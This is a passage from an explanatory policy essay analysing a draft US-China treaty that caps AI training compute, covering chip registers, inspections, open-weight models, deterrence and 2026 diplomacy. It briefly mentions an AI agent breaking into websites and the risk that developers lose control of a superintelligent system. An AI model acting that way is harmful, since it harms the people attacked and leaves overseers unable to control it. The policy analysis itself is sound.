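The proposed treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. This limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. Crossing those thresholds only triggers duties. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

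The draft sets a lower cap, 10^23 operations, on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Otherwise, developers could keep improving a strong old model. The table applies these limits to some familiar training runs, as if a developer repeated them after the treaty took effect.

| Training run | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---:|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
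| Reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero | About 6.6 × 10^23 | Banned, as further training of an existing model |
| Training DeepSeek's V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B from scratch | 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned |

Scher and colleagues set the cap below what the leading models of 2025 needed because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap warships they already had. They call their numbers guesses, and the coalition could change them or make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

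A cap on compute would not hold capabilities down for long by itself. If efficiency rises threefold a year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years less than one H100 could do work that now takes 16. Some advances also come suddenly, such as the transformer, which alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But the usual argument for governing compute is that governments cannot hold back information. This treaty would require them to control information as well as chips, and a single published paper could do lasting damage to the treaty.

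### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and give the coalition a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Members would have to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving any AI chips. Owners could scrap broken chips only under supervision.

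The 16-chip limit would make illegal training on unregistered hardware very slow. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations. But many university departments and startups can afford a cluster of that size, so inspectors would have far more sites to watch than if the treaty covered only the largest data centres.

The first inventory of chips would be the hardest. Just 1 percent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have brought into China, if left off the register and gathered in one place, could complete 10^24 operations in less than five days. Scher and colleagues accept that voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They want intelligence agencies to check the register against supply-chain records, power use and tips from insiders. Location checks like those Congress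 is considering would help mainly with chips not yet sold.

Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are being used for. Ansari found that the technical tools most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Power meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but inspectors cannot use them to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

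A secure meter inside the chip would be a more precise tool. It would count the chip's work against a licence and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. In one design that Ansari describes, the extra circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype, and he cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them.

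For the first several years, then, the treaty would depend on people visiting data centres. Experience with arms control is somewhat encouraging. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I treaty on nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Ansari argues that chips, like nuclear safeguards, need to make tampering visible but not impossible. That standard works for governments that fear getting caught, but it would not stop one that had decided to break the treaty openly.

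### Models that are already public

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Several have public weights, including Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek's V3 and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI trained with about 5 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have passed the cap after training on only 1.6 trillion tokens, so it almost certainly exceeded the cap too.

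The draft makes no attempt to recall these models, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. It tries only to prevent large improvements. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, a user could train the model on about 16 billion tokens without approval:

10^22 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10

That is much more than someone would need to remove the model's refusals, and probably enough to make it better at a specialised task such as hacking. The user could also give K3 tools or let it reason for longer, since the training limits do not apply to methods that leave the parameters unchanged.

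The chip rules give the coalition some indirect control over the largest open-weight models. A cluster also has to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up more than twice that, so anyone running it at a normal speed would need a registered cluster. Llama 3.1 405B would take up less than a third of the limit, so people could run it on an unregistered cluster without the coalition knowing.

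Delay makes this problem worse. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, V3 was near the frontier, and much stronger models such as K3 have since become public. A treaty signed in 2028 would leave every model developers had published by then in circulation. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive.

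### Countries that refuse to join

Members would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. They would also promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop dangerous development outside the coalition. These measures would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

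The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Suppose an Indian company trained a customer-service model using 2 × 10^24 operations, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. If India had not joined, the coalition could treat the company's project as a threat to humanity. The presumption means inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended, but it could turn an ordinary commercial project into an international crisis.

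The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down. They consider that record inadequate for superintelligence, because they think a single system built anywhere could kill everyone.

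A chip embargo could work against a small country that has to import its hardware, but it would have to be extremely tight. About 350 H100s could reach the cap in twelve weeks, and smugglers have moved far more than that past the existing American controls. If China stayed out of the treaty, it could also make its own chips, although fewer and weaker ones than Nvidia's.

Taiwan poses a different problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear example. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

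### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats between rival states. Its central idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state saw a rival close to building an AI that could dominate everyone else, it would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference and moving on to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this response and hold back from an all-out attempt to build such an AI. The strategy also calls for keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile regimes.

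Deterrence can apply to a state that would never join a treaty, and it lets ordinary AI development continue. But states would have no agreed line between ordinary development and a bid for dominance. A government might attack a harmless project because of bad intelligence, or miss a dangerous one because the decisive advance was in algorithms and the data centre looked the same as before. A cap with inspections would at least give governments some shared evidence before they acted.

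Both proposals ultimately rely on force. The draft treaty allows it as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues note that chips gathered in known facilities are easier to disable. Neither proposal offers much against open-weight models. A startup that publishes its weights is not trying to dominate other states, and once the weights are public, a rival has nothing left to sabotage.

Deterrence also doesn't address the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, that a developer loses control of its own system. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If two governments each wrongly believe that their own project is safe, threatening each other would not correct the mistake.

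### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for telling each other about incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in Scher and colleagues' sense. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions the dialogue and the channel but no limits on training.

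Even an incident channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents, according to consultant Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. An agent breaking into websites in the other country would likely qualify. So far the United States has only state laws requiring companies to report such incidents.

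Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two countries measured dangerous capabilities the same way, they could more easily agree on a limit later. Scher and colleagues propose a similar sequence, starting with openness and confidence-building and ending with the full ban.

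Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Chinese state media gave a more general account. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi is reported as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

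Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person has to do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved but might not prevent mistakes. The understanding concerns the use of AI and would not slow its development.

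Trump's remarks make it hard to tell how much further he would go. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulation. But at the summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would include a treaty that let Chinese inspectors veto American training runs.

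The dispute over chips also continued. Washington had announced its limits on remote access only days before the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disagreement over export controls as unresolved. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop.

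Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported that officials planned another round of the dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had chaired the first round in September. In early December, it was not publicly known whether the November round had produced anything new.

### Training with no single operator

A treaty between governments assumes that each large training run has an owner in some country. Open networks challenge that assumption because participants in different places contribute processors over the internet, and software combines their work into one model. One such network trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

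That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and about half the cap in the draft treaty. If the largest such runs tripled every year, they would pass the treaty's cap in about eight months and the European threshold in a little under three years. If they grew tenfold a year, they would reach the European threshold in about 16 months. Past growth may not continue, since a larger network needs more volunteers or more money to pay them.

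*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 study, found that developers could use dispersed hardware to exceed the limits in such proposals.

For a distributed training run, deciding whom to regulate would be harder than deciding whether the run was legal. Under the draft treaty, chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster wherever they are, so a network like the one behind Covenant-72B would need registration and approval. But under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would be present in the training facility, and such a network has no single facility. Each government could act only against participants on its own territory, and those elsewhere could continue.

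Under European law, the group that publishes the finished weights could count as the model's provider and owe a provider's duties. This works if authorities can identify and locate the group, and it has something to lose. If the publisher is anonymous, authorities could turn to the people who write and maintain the coordinating software, who are likely to be far fewer than the processors in the network. Those people might reply that they only publish code and do not train anything.

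Authorities could also hold hardware owners responsible. A person who lends one graphics card contributes almost nothing to the total and may not know how large the run is. Prosecuting thousands of such people would be costly and unpopular. A duty on those who contribute whole clusters would be fairer and would probably cover much of the computing power in a network that depends on professional hardware.

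### Registers, informers and money

The same study recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters. How useful these measures are depends on whether developers are trying to hide their project.

A chip register is most useful against a company or government that buys in bulk. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, so inspectors can compare those records with the register and use any gap to decide where to start looking. The Megaspeed case showed that inspectors cannot tell from such a gap where the chips have gone. A register is much less useful for consumer graphics cards, which shops sell in large numbers to gamers.

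Inspections can fill some of these gaps. Under the draft, members could demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the draft allows.

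Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a secret project, because a large training run needs engineers, and one of them can reveal more than a satellite image. The draft treaty includes protection and incentives for people who come forward. But an employee of a secret military laboratory might face prison or worse, so governments would probably have to offer resettlement abroad as well as money.

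Investigators can also follow payments for chips, electricity and data-centre space. Epoch AI has already used mismatched trade statistics to help estimate smuggling into China. The treaty's low cap makes payments harder to trace, because a run of 10^24 operations would cost only about $1 million at 2024 rental prices, which would hardly stand out at a large company. With a cap of 10^26, a run at the limit would cost around $100 million and be easier to trace, but the cap would allow training on a scale that Scher and colleagues consider far too dangerous.

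Open networks are easy to find, because they have to attract participants and usually publish their results, but they are hard to stop. Governments could pressure the companies that host their software and any exchange that handles payments to participants. This would make a network smaller and slower, but it would not work well if a country outside the treaty welcomed the network.

### Power inside the coalition

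Critics can object to the power the treaty would create as well as to its feasibility. The United States and China would approve every sizeable training run in the world. A French hospital that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations might need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the coalition had exempted medical uses. France would have no vote on the council unless the two founders admitted it. Governments would also gain lists of researchers and a reason to question them about their work.

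Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people in one company could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as protections. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the coalition would hold its powers throughout that time, before the danger had arrived. A fixed expiry date, with renewal by vote, would reduce this risk, but developers could wait for that date.

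Even if nobody abused the treaty, its members would give up the medical, scientific and commercial benefits of better general models. Investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, which the treaty could undermine. The American government might also have to compensate owners whose chips it moved, since the constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use.

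These burdens become much harder to justify if a major state stays out. Suppose the United States and its allies stopped and China did not. By Scher and colleagues' own estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and after that it would lead. Chinese developers would lose the chance to learn from new American models, which might slow them somewhat. The members would keep their chips and could still use existing models, but they would have given up their lead for a short delay. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other, like the companies in the race models.

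The treaty could take effect only after both countries had ratified it, so that neither stopped alone. This would not protect either country if the other left later. The draft lets countries keep their chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that left might be able to resume training quickly, giving the rest little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more. It would also end most of the useful work those chips do now, and Scher and colleagues chose not to propose it.
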